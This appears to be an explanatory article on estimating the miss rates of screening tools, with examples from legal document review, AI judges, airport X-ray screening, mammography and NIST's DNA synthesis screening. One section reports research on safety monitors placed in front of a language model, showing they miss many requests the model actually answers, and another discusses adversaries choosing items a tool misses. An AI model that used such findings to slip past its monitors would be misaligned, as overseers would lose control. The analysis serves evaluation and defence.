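Reviewers who read all 1,094 flagged items know that the tool caught 95 real hazards. If its sensitivity is 95%, there were 95/0.95 = 100 hazards in all, and it missed five. The sensitivity can come from an earlier test or from hazards that the developer plants in the live stream. If the tool flags 190 of 200 planted hazards, the estimated total is again 95 × 200/190 = 100.

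Planting hazards in the live stream also tests the reviewers. If they wrongly clear one in ten of the hazards that reach them, they will confirm about 86 of the 95 real catches, and dividing by 95% gives an estimated total of only 90. If the planted hazards go through the same reviewers, who confirm 171 of the 200, dividing by that rate (85.5%) brings the estimate back to 100. The number missed is then between 14 and 15, including the hazards that the reviewers cleared.

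In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) criticise lawyers for leaving out such losses. In their example, keyword filtering finds 70% of the relevant documents, ranking software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the relevant ones they read. The whole process finds 42% of the relevant documents (70% × 80% × 75%), but a lawyer who tested only the software would report 80%.

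Scaling up the miss rate assumes that the tool catches real hazards as often as planted ones. If it catches only 60% of real hazards, 95 catches imply about 158 hazards, of which 63 were missed, but the formula still gives five misses. The developer could not detect this error from the counts. Sampling error matters much less. The 95% interval for the tool's miss rate, 2.4% to 9.0%, corresponds to about two to nine missed hazards.

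### Sampling the items that the tool passed

In an elusion test, the tester looks for misses among the real items that the tool passed, so the test doesn't need planted hazards. It comes from lawsuits in which each side has to search a huge collection of documents for relevant ones, usually with software. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents among those that nobody reviewed. The equivalent for a screening tool is the residual hazard rate.

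In e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), Herbert Roitblat explains how to use elusion as a pass-or-fail test. The search passes if no relevant document appears in a random sample large enough to rule out an unacceptable elusion rate.

In the running example, suppose a tester reads 3,000 of the 98,906 passed items and finds no hazards. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the passed items, or about 99, could still be hazards. The tool caught 95, so the tester can conclude only that sensitivity is above about 49% (95 of 194). The tool actually missed five hazards, and a sample of 3,000 would contain 0.15 of them on average. Even if the tool had missed 40, the sample would contain none of them about three times in ten.

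To show a sensitivity above 90%, the tester would have to read about 24,000 passed items without finding a hazard. But the passed items contain five hazards, and a sample of that size would include at least one about three times in four, in which case the tester would have to read even more.

Lawyers have often used a sample of 2,399 documents, large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* calls this "an odd fixation". In the running example, two percentage points of the passed items is 1,978 items, nearly twenty times the number of hazards in the whole stream. Grossman and Cormack warn that these samples give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than the stated one. Such samples may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

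The people who check the sample make mistakes too. If a checker wrongly marks one harmless item in a thousand as hazardous, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three false finds, which add about 99 to the estimate of missed hazards after scaling up. Checking every apparent miss a second time should remove most of these errors. Checkers who know that the tool passed an item may make the opposite mistake and overlook a hazard, so the tester should mix flagged items into the sample without labels.

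### Verification bias

If people check only the items the tool flags, they know only about the hazards it caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. This is an extreme case of verification bias, which arises when the tool's output affects which items people check.

The false-alarm rate is distorted too. Suppose reviewers check all 1,094 flagged items and 1,000 random passed items, and find no hazards among the passed items. Among the items they checked, the tool caught all 95 hazards and flagged 999 of 1,999 harmless items, a false-alarm rate of 50%.

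The usual correction is to weight each checked item by the number of items it represents. Reviewers checked every flagged item, so each counts once, while each passed item they checked counts 98.9 times. The false-alarm rate then returns to 1%, but the estimated sensitivity stays at 100% because the sample contains no missed hazards to weight.

Testers can improve their chances of finding a miss by reading more of the passed items that scored just below the alarm threshold. Suppose they read the 1,000 highest-scoring passed items and find four hazards, then read 2,000 of the other 97,906 and find none. They would estimate sensitivity at 95/99, or 96%, but up to about 147 hazards could remain among the low-scoring items. Sampling by score is good at finding hazards that the tool nearly flagged, but it helps much less with those that scored very low, which may matter most.

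Hazards can also be lost among items that a person has already read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented search of 5 million documents. (ACEDS is an association of specialists in electronic legal documents. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, works for a company in the field and has advised plaintiffs, who usually want a more thorough search.)

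| Group of documents | Size | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Weight | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 500 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 1,500 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 80,000 |

A tester who samples only the unreviewed documents has to assume that the reviewers were always right, and estimates recall at 250,000/330,000, or 76%. The estimate from all three samples is lower, at 225,000/605,000, or 37%, because reviewers read and wrongly set aside most of the missed documents. Without the weights, the same samples would give 450/690, or 65%.

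Real searches show similar gaps. ACEDS cites a 2024 study in which recall was 91% in one instance by the elusion method but 55% when estimated from a sample of every group. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the software reported 100% recall because an elusion sample of the documents it discarded contained nothing relevant. A blinded expert who read a random sample of the whole collection estimated recall at 64%. Both figures can be correct, since the 100% accounts only for what the software discarded, while the 64% also includes the human reviewers' mistakes. Customers need the second figure because both the software and the reviewers can miss relevant documents.

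Some definitions of an elusion test cover reviewers' mistakes. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent case in which the documents to be sampled included those that reviewers had rejected as well as those that no search term had matched. The equivalent for an AI screen is to sample the flagged items that moderators cleared along with the items the tool passed.

### Working back from the number of flags

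Sometimes nobody has checked the flags, and the tester knows only how many there were. The share of items that the tool flags, *q*, is made up of hits and false alarms:

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for the prevalence gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge other models' output. In the running example, the tool flags 1.094% of items, so the estimate is (1.094% − 1%)/(95% − 1%), or 0.1%. That is 100 hazards, and the tool misses five of them.

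The answer is correct here only because the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. The numerator is a difference of 0.094 percentage points, and the developer's 2,000 blanks are too few to measure the false-alarm rate that precisely. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.6% to 1.5%. With the same number of flags, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% gives a prevalence of 0.52%, or about 520 hazards, and a rate of 1.5% gives −0.43%. If reviewers have checked the flags, scaling up from the 95 confirmed hazards is far more precise because it doesn't use the false-alarm rate.

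The estimated prevalence is negative whenever the tool flags a smaller share of items than its false-alarm rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that a negative prevalence is meaningless, and some researchers replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the estimate was set to zero whenever GPT-5.4 called a smaller share of pairs similar.

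Replacing one negative estimate with zero does little harm if the tester also gives an interval. Replacing all the negative estimates in a large set before averaging is a mistake, because it removes the errors below zero and keeps the ones above. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that this made the average estimate too high when the true prevalence was at most 5% and the false-positive rate was at least 5%.

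A well-known survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem as the running example. According to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), 1.5% of participants tested positive, and the test's measured false-positive rate was 0.5%. That rate came from two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, and its exact interval extends to 1.8%, so all the positives in the survey could have been false. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that the data are compatible with a prevalence of 0%, although common sense rules that out for such a large county. Uncertainty about the test's sensitivity, anywhere from 80% to 95%, made no difference.

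The formula also becomes unstable when a tool barely distinguishes hazards from harmless items. The denominator, *s* − *f*, is again Peirce's number, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when it is small. If it is 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimated prevalence by 20 percentage points.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated quality gate for an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human review confirmed 23 defects. Because the gate flagged nothing, *q* is zero and the estimated prevalence can't be above zero. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored each conversation, but the gate didn't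 use its scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model noted a suspected bug in 125 and the gate failed none.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a gate flags nothing, nobody can work out the true defect rate without human data. That is right for this gate, but because its sensitivity is near zero, not because it raised no flags. If a tool known to catch 95% of defective conversations flagged none of 100, a tester could be 95% confident that the defect rate was below about 3%. Testers need the human data to measure the tool's sensitivity.

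### Counting with two tools

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the first catch, releasing it and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. A tester can apply the same method, capture–recapture, to two screening tools. Suppose tool A catches 95 hazards and tool B catches 80, and 76 of them are the same. A caught 76 of B's 80, or 95%. If A is no better at catching B's hazards than other hazards, its overall sensitivity is also about 95%, and the total is

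(caught by A × caught by B)/caught by both = 95 × 80/76 = 100

Together the tools found 99 different hazards, so there was one that both missed. Only confirmed hazards should go into the formula, because two tools may raise quite different false alarms, and counting these as hazards would inflate the total.

The method also works for people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators independently read 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, with 8 in common. This gives an estimated total of about 17 defective conversations, of which the two had found 16 between them. Zhang and colleagues judged that nearly all the disagreements were real defects that one annotator had overlooked.

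The estimate is too low when both tools tend to miss the same hazards. If A's 95 catches included all 80 of B's, the formula would give 95 × 80/80 = 95, leaving out the five hazards that both tools missed. Running one tool twice shows how large the error can be. Tuzhykov sent the same 1,179 harmful cases through the fraud-screening service in repeated runs. The counts imply that the second run flagged 1,063 cases, the third flagged 1,067, and both flagged 1,045 of the same cases. The formula puts the total at 1,085, which implies that the two runs together missed less than one case, when they actually missed 94.

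Two different language models are less alike than two runs of the same service, but they may still miss the same carefully worded message, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. Tools that specialise in different hazards make the estimate too high. If one handles only English and the other only Ukrainian, they catch no hazards in common and the formula divides by zero.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to decide when lawyers can stop reading. The method estimates how many relevant documents they haven't found, and a cautious version uses the 95% interval instead of the best estimate. The method did well in simulations but needed a new way of sampling documents, because such estimators don't fit ordinary software-ranked review.

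### Good error rates, rare errors

Medical physicists calculate radiation doses for patients and check each other's work. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could do this checking. Each model saw a colleague's full worksheet in one version of the test and only the final result in the other. Half the calculations were correct, and half had one planted error. Most models checked 150 of each kind in each version, and the two most expensive checked 75.

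Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both versions and raised false alarms on at most 4% of correct calculations. The other seven did worse, and four of them raised significantly more false alarms when they couldn't see the worksheet. The false-alarm rate for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, rose from 5.3% to 38.7%.

Nusrat then calculated what share of alarms would be correct if 1% of calculations contained an error. The table gives this share for six models that saw only the result, with a conservative lower bound in brackets. The last column gives the residual hazard rate, calculated from the same figures.

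| Model | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Errors among accepted calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.7% | 0% | 100% (28%) | 1 in 3,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 2.0% | 34% (15%) | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 4.0% | 20% (10%) | 1 in 14,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7% | 10.7% | 9% (5%) | 1 in 6,600 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.7% | 24.7% | 4% (3%) | 1 in 2,200 |
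| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 38.7% | 2% (2%) | 1 in 1,500 |

In a clinic with 10,000 calculations, 100 of them wrong, gpt-oss-20b would raise about 3,800 false alarms to catch 96 errors. A vendor could still make it sound excellent by quoting only the last column. The model's false alarms could also do harm if a busy physicist trusted them. Every false alarm from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b in this version came with a "corrected" value that was wrong.

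GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect 100% is also less certain than it looks. With no false alarms on 150 correct calculations, the true rate could still be 2.4%, and most of its alarms would then be false. The same goes for the three of Tuzhykov's six categories in which the service flagged no harmless English messages: at a prevalence of 1%, as few as one flag in five might be correct. (GPT-6.1 Sol's five misses came from a flaw in the test. The colleague's number was correct for a different quantity, and the question didn't restate which quantity it wanted.)

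All these shares hold only if the models would catch real errors as often as planted ones. Most of the planted errors were large, with 55% changing the result by more than a fifth. Flagging any result outside the usual range, with no calculation, would catch 37% of the planted errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Nusrat planted no errors in the input data, and medical physicists have not yet reviewed the reference answers.

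Detection can be much worse for a subtler error. Some treatment calculations need a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient, and leaving it out changes the result by 3% to 6.5%. After several models missed this omission in the main test, Nusrat planted it in 20 worksheets. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 caught it in all 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had caught 99% of the errors in the main worksheet test, caught it in 3. If a clinic's calculations contained 20 such omissions and no other errors, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would probably catch about three. Dividing three by the 99% sensitivity would then give an estimated total of about three errors instead of 20.

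## Whether planted hazards stand for real ones

A clinic that trusted Claude Sonnet 5.5 because it caught 99% of planted errors would be relying on an argument that users of screening tools seldom spell out. For the tool in the running example, it goes like this:

1. The tool catches 95% of planted hazards.
2. Planted hazards are like real ones.
3. So the tool catches about 95% of real hazards.

Catch trials estimate a tool's detection rate for planted hazards, with a margin of error that depends on the number of trials. They provide no evidence that planted hazards resemble real ones, because every hazard in the test was planted. Running 20,000 trials instead of 200 would only make the estimate for planted hazards more precise.

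Planted hazards must be as easy to detect, on average, as real ones, though they can differ in other ways. Suppose the tool catches 99% of blatant hazards and 59% of subtle ones. On a test set that is nine-tenths blatant, it scores 95%. If 60% of real hazards are subtle, it catches only 75% of real hazards, and in the running example it misses 25 instead of 5. (Conformal guarantees weaken for the same reason when new hazards come from a different source.) A tester who knew the real mix could reweight the results, but people are least likely to have found and counted the subtle hazards.

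### Why testers plant hazards, and what can go wrong

Testers plant hazards mainly because real ones are rare. If one item in a thousand is hazardous, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 items to find the 59 hazards needed to put an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate when the tool misses none. For some weapons, there may be no real cases. Planting also makes the labels more certain and lets testers vary the difficulty. They can also send planted hazards through the whole system, including its reviewers, as people do when they place test orders with DNA companies.

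A planted hazard can be a real one taken from an earlier case. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. Radiologists had originally read some of the 50 cancer scans as negative, one or two years before a later scan revealed the disease. A test set of only cancers that radiologists had caught would leave out many of the hard ones. A company makes the same mistake when it builds its test set from incidents that its own tool flagged.

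Hazards written for a test tend to be cruder than real ones, partly because testers want to be sure the labels are right. If two experts disagree about whether a message is a threat, the tester will probably drop it, even though ambiguous messages are likely to be the hardest for the tool as well. Most of the planted errors in Nusrat's test of medical calculations were large.

If one language model writes all the hazardous messages, the tool may respond to that model's style rather than to the hazard, so the same model should write the blanks too. The results will also be too good if the vendor trained the tool on the test items or on others from the same collection.

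### Artificial threats in airport X-rays

Airports routinely plant hazards using threat image projection, in which a computer adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports it, and many airports use the hit rate to judge their staff. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

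Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 of the images, deliberately including extra ones that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found that 34% of images looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a scene that no attacker would create, like a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag.

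Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. By their figures, visible flaws in the images can explain only part of that rate, because even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the others. But raters could report only the flaws they noticed, and few had ever seen a real bomb in an X-ray, so even the realistic-looking images may be easier to detect than real threats.

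The hit rate can still be useful for comparing screeners. Those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test, so their ranking may be right even if everyone's hit rate is too high.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Researchers can seldom compare a tool's performance on planted and real hazards, because they have too few real ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, had plenty, because their hazards were wrong answers from a language model. The model, GPT-5.1, turned questions into database queries and wrote answers from the results. A scoring system then decided whether to show each answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. (Venkat and Anjali founded the company that develops the system, though the results are hardly flattering to it.)

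The score draws on fixed rules (such as whether the tables in a query exist), the opinion of a second language model acting as judge, and whether five attempts at the same question agree. To test it, Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers labelled correct. The system withheld all 240 answers with errors that the fixed rules were built to catch. The table shows the other four kinds, which depended on the judge, followed by the 410 answers that GPT-5.1 really got wrong.

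| Error | Withheld with the error | Withheld without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time window | 90% | 42% | 48 |
| Planted: wrong aggregate | 75% | 38% | 37 |
| Planted: intent flipped | 75% | 33% | 42 |
| Planted: partial answer | 70% | 33% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1's own wrong answers | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8 |

The two rates in the drop from 70–90% to 43.7% are not strictly comparable. The system had already withheld at least a third of the answers before anyone planted errors in them, so the planted errors don't account for all of the 70–90%. Among answers it had not already withheld, the planted errors caused it to withhold 70% to 91%.

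A real wrong answer has no earlier, correct version to compare it with, so the table's last row uses the nearest equivalent, the share of GPT-5.1's correct answers that the system withheld (35.7%). The gap between planted and real errors remains after allowing for false alarms. A planted error raised the chance of withholding by at least 37 percentage points, while the system withheld real wrong answers only 8 points more often than correct ones.

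The planted errors also differed in kind from the real ones. Venkat and Anjali took the planted errors from the checklist that the score was designed around and used equal numbers of each type, whereas the real errors came in whatever mix GPT-5.1 produced. The planted errors were all in answers that GPT-5.1 had originally got right, so those questions may have been easier than the ones where it made real errors.

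Many real errors would also pass every item on the checklist. In an illustrative case from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The model counts the rows that name the state in the location column and answers 2. The right answer is 213, but staff stopped filling in that column years ago. The model's answer would still pass because the table exists, the matching rows are counted correctly and the number appears in the results. If all five attempts make the same mistake, their agreement counts in the answer's favour.

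Venkat and Anjali recommend reporting detection of planted errors beside detection of real ones. Even a few real hazards can reveal a large gap. Suppose a company has 20 real hazards from before it installed its tool, and the tool catches 14 of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to hazards like these runs from 46% to 88%, which rules out a sensitivity of 95%. To avoid verification bias, the 20 hazards must come from a source that doesn't depend on the tool.

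### Hazards that another safeguard would stop

Even a test set of real hazards can mislead readers about how much protection a screening tool adds if another safeguard would stop many of those hazards anyway. Companies often put a monitor in front of a language model that is already trained to refuse harmful requests. If the monitor does nothing but block requests, it adds protection only when the model would have answered.

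Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how well seven monitors do on those requests. Four read the request's text, and three (the two probes and Latent Guard) read the model's internal activations. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, then tested it on 647 harmful requests. The model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, had eight chances to respond to each request, and Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne tested three versions of each request, and the table uses the version the model answered most often. In that version, the model answered 340 requests and refused 307.

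| Monitor | All requests flagged | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 6.4 for Llama Guard 3. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the two rates, so catching more refused requests raises a monitor's overall score. All three monitors that read activations have a higher overall sensitivity than Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard catches more of the answered requests, about 88 compared with 71 for the linear probe. The differences are small, but they show that overall sensitivity can rank two monitors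 in the wrong order, so planted hazards can be misleading even when they are used only to compare tools.

Because of the same pattern, multiplying the failure rates of two layers of defence underestimates how many requests get past both. The model answers 53% of the requests and the linear probe misses 57%. About 42% get past both, compared with about 30% if the two failed independently, because the probe misses a larger share of the requests that the model answers.

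Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. This is right for a monitor that only blocks requests. The company then needs to measure the monitor's sensitivity on requests the model answers, and repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model. Karne's claim is too strong if the company also uses flags to find people who keep making requests the model refuses, or if it may later switch to a model that refuses less.

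### When the reference label is wrong

Suppose that 2% of the running example's 200 catch trials, or four items, are really harmless and someone labelled them hazardous by mistake. The tool flags only 1% of harmless items, so it almost certainly passes all four, and the tester counts four misses. Of the ten misses in the test, only about six are then real, and the true miss rate is 6 in 196, or 3.1%, instead of 5%. With *e* for the share of mislabelled catch trials, *m* for the true miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

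measured miss rate = (1 − *e*)*m* + *e*(1 − *f*)

When *e* is 2%, a tool that really misses 5% of hazards appears to miss 6.9%, and a perfect tool with a 1% false-alarm rate appears to miss about 2%. Running more trials with the same labelling errors won't lower these apparent miss rates.

Labeling mistakes in the other direction make the tool look better than it is. Suppose the people who label the items overlook four subtle hazards and the tool passes them too, so the tester records four correct passes. The tool has missed 14 of 204 hazards, or 6.9%, but the test still shows 10 of 200, or 5%, and nothing in the results reveals the error. A developer who rechecks only the ten recorded misses may find harmless items among them but will never find the four overlooked hazards, so the recheck can only lower the miss rate. It is fairer to mix the recorded misses with a sample of the recorded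 correct passes and have someone relabel them all without knowing which is which.

Label errors can be much more common than 2% when the judgement is difficult. The benchmark that Venkat and Anjali used counts an answer as correct only if the query returns exactly the same rows as a reference query, and by that rule GPT-5.1 got 54% right. The rule rejects some good answers, for instance those that give names in place of ID numbers, so they had another language model judge the answers instead. It put the accuracy at 73%. When they rebuilt the labelling system and ran it on the same answers, the figure was 83%. (Each system left out answers it found unclear, so the sets differ slightly.)

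The rebuilt system changed 114 labels from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. If those 114 answers were in fact right, and the score withheld them as often as other right answers, it would have withheld about 47% of the truly wrong answers instead of 43.7%. Label error on that scale would explain little of the gap between planted and real errors. Two people checked the model's labels on only ten answers, from a second benchmark, and agreed with all of them. Only three of those answers were chosen at random, and even ten random answers with no disagreements would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

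Planting reduces such errors but doesn't abolish them. GPT-6.1 Sol's five "misses" in Nusrat's test, for example, were on calculations whose description was unclear.

### Reviewers who seldom see a hazard

A screening tool's flags usually go to human reviewers, and people miss more hazards when hazards are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

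Evans and colleagues tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers because cancers are rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload, slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen radiologists took part, and one of them read each added case. Later, six of the fourteen read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in normal work, and seven of those 15 were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

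Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using a game in which players inspect luggage for illegal items. The miss rates in the table's last row are calculated from the detection rates in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Searchers | Prevalence when rare | Missed | Prevalence when common | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
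| Laboratory volunteers | 1% | 30% | 50% | 7% |
| Radiologists | about 1% | 30% | 50% | 12% |
| Players of the luggage game | under 0.15% per item | 73% | over 1% per item | 8% |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rarity in working conditions. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that no patient's care depended on their answers, and in the game, the rare and common items were different objects. Together, though, the comparisons make it very likely that rarity has some effect.

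The main cause seems to be a higher threshold for saying "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, while d′ showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right. Reviewers at work rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how much their threshold shifts.

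A change of threshold explains Evans and colleagues' figures less well. If only the threshold had changed, the radiologists' false-alarm rate should have fallen from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in normal work. It was 20%, but with only 50 cancer-free cases, the exact interval runs from 10% to 34%, so the difference could be due to chance. Attention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

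For people who review only flagged items, the prevalence of hazards equals the tool's precision. In the running example, 8.7% of flagged items are hazardous, so reviewers see hazards far more often than if they read everything. If the alarm threshold is lowered until the false-alarm rate is 5%, the tool catches 99 hazards instead of 95, but only 1.9% of its flags are hazardous. If the reviewers' own miss rate then rose from, say, 20% to 25%, they would confirm fewer hazards at the more sensitive setting, 74 instead of 76.

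A test with planted hazards can hide this problem. If a tester adds 200 hazards to the example's stream at once and the tool flags 190, 22% of flagged items are hazardous instead of 8.7%. Reviewers will probably catch more hazards that week, both real and planted, than usual. Adding the hazards slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, keeps the test closer to ordinary work. They suggest that hospitals could use such insertions as a regular audit.

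Airports use threat image projection partly to exploit the same effect, making threats less rare so that screeners keep looking for them. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), new screeners searched five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, where threats were rare again.

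*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a group of researchers who tried several remedies. Only bursts of common targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. For mammograms, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each case. A company that plants hazards among its flags should therefore do so mainly to measure its reviewers, and should not assume that it also improves their performance.

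### People who choose what to send

A miss rate measured on random test items applies to real hazards that come in roughly the same mix. It doesn't apply when someone deliberately chooses items the tool is likely to miss. Suppose a tool catches every hazard except one kind that makes up 1% of the hazards in the test set. Its measured sensitivity will be about 99%, but it will catch nothing from a person who sends only that kind.

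If a tool catches 299 out of 299 planted hazards, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but it may still have a weakness that a determined person could exploit. That person needs only one hazard that works and may be able to try many times, so the chance of success could be far above 1%. More trials would lower the 1% bound, but it would still describe how common missed hazards are in the test set, not how hard they are to find.

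Testing for deliberate evasion requires skilled people to try to get hazards past the tool under controlled conditions. If they fail, that shows the tool resisted attempts by people with their knowledge, access and time. Someone with more of any of these might succeed, and random trials can't measure how likely that is, no matter how many are run.

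## DNA synthesis screening as a worked case

Companies that make DNA to order can test their screening every month on hazardous and harmless items from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST has published the pass marks and typical scores, which is enough to work out how informative a pass is.

### What counts as a sequence of concern

US guidance has defined a sequence of concern mainly by its origin. A provider compares each stretch of 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) in a customer's order with known sequences. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a stretch is of concern if its best match comes from a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, unless an identical stretch also occurs in an unregulated organism or toxin.

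This rule only roughly separates dangerous DNA from harmless DNA. Many sequences unique to regulated organisms are benign, and some hazardous sequences come from other sources, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), which came out of workshops with DNA providers and toolmakers.

Tools also apply the rule differently. Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues (2024), in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, ran four tools on sequences from three groups of regulated organisms. The tools agreed on all sequences from orbiviruses, which infect livestock, and flagged 99.87% of them. They conflicted on 11.1% of sequences from the bacterium *Francisella tularensis*, and more than a third of the judgements they agreed on were "optional flag", meaning no tool flagged or cleared the sequence. For the fungus *Coccidioides*, nearly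 five-sixths of the agreed judgements were "optional flag".

Anyone who builds a test for DNA synthesis screening tools has to label ambiguous sequences hazardous, label them harmless, or leave them out. NIST wanted only clear cases, so its results show how well tools perform on the easier part of the problem.

### Six tools and 999 sequences

For the hazardous sequences, NIST took genes from regulated bacteria and viruses that public databases link to disease, and looked for 200-letter fragments found only in regulated organisms. For the harmless sequences, it cut 50 random fragments from each of ten harmless genomes, five from bacteria and five from viruses that infect bacteria. The final set had 500 harmless sequences and 499 hazardous ones, because NIST dropped one hazardous fragment that was too short. NIST shuffled the sequences and replaced their names with numbers. Four developers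 ran their own tools on the set, and NIST ran the other two tools.

The table gives the results from *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence*, which doesn't identify the tools. The numbers of misses are calculated from the published rates.

| Tool | Hazards missed, of 499 | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 99.8% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
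| B | 17 | 96.6% | 0% | 98.3% |
| C | 2 | 99.6% | 2.2% | 98.7% |
| D | 1 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 98.2% |
| E | 24 | 95.2% | 0.6% | 97.3% |
| F | 1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Every tool has sensitivity above 95% and accuracy above 97%, but tool B missed 17 hazards and raised no false alarms, while tool D, with almost the same accuracy, missed one hazard and raised about 17 false alarms. For tool E, the exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 3.1% to 7.1%, so its true sensitivity on hazards like these could be below 95%.

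All six tools agreed with NIST's label on 923 of the 999 sequences. On 72 of the other 76, only one tool disagreed, and no sequence had more than two tools against it. NIST and the developers traced the disagreements largely to differences over what counts as a concern:

- One fragment is unique to the mpox virus as DNA, but the piece of protein it encodes also occurs in cowpox, which is unregulated. Two tools let it through. The guidance doesn't specify whether to compare DNA or protein.
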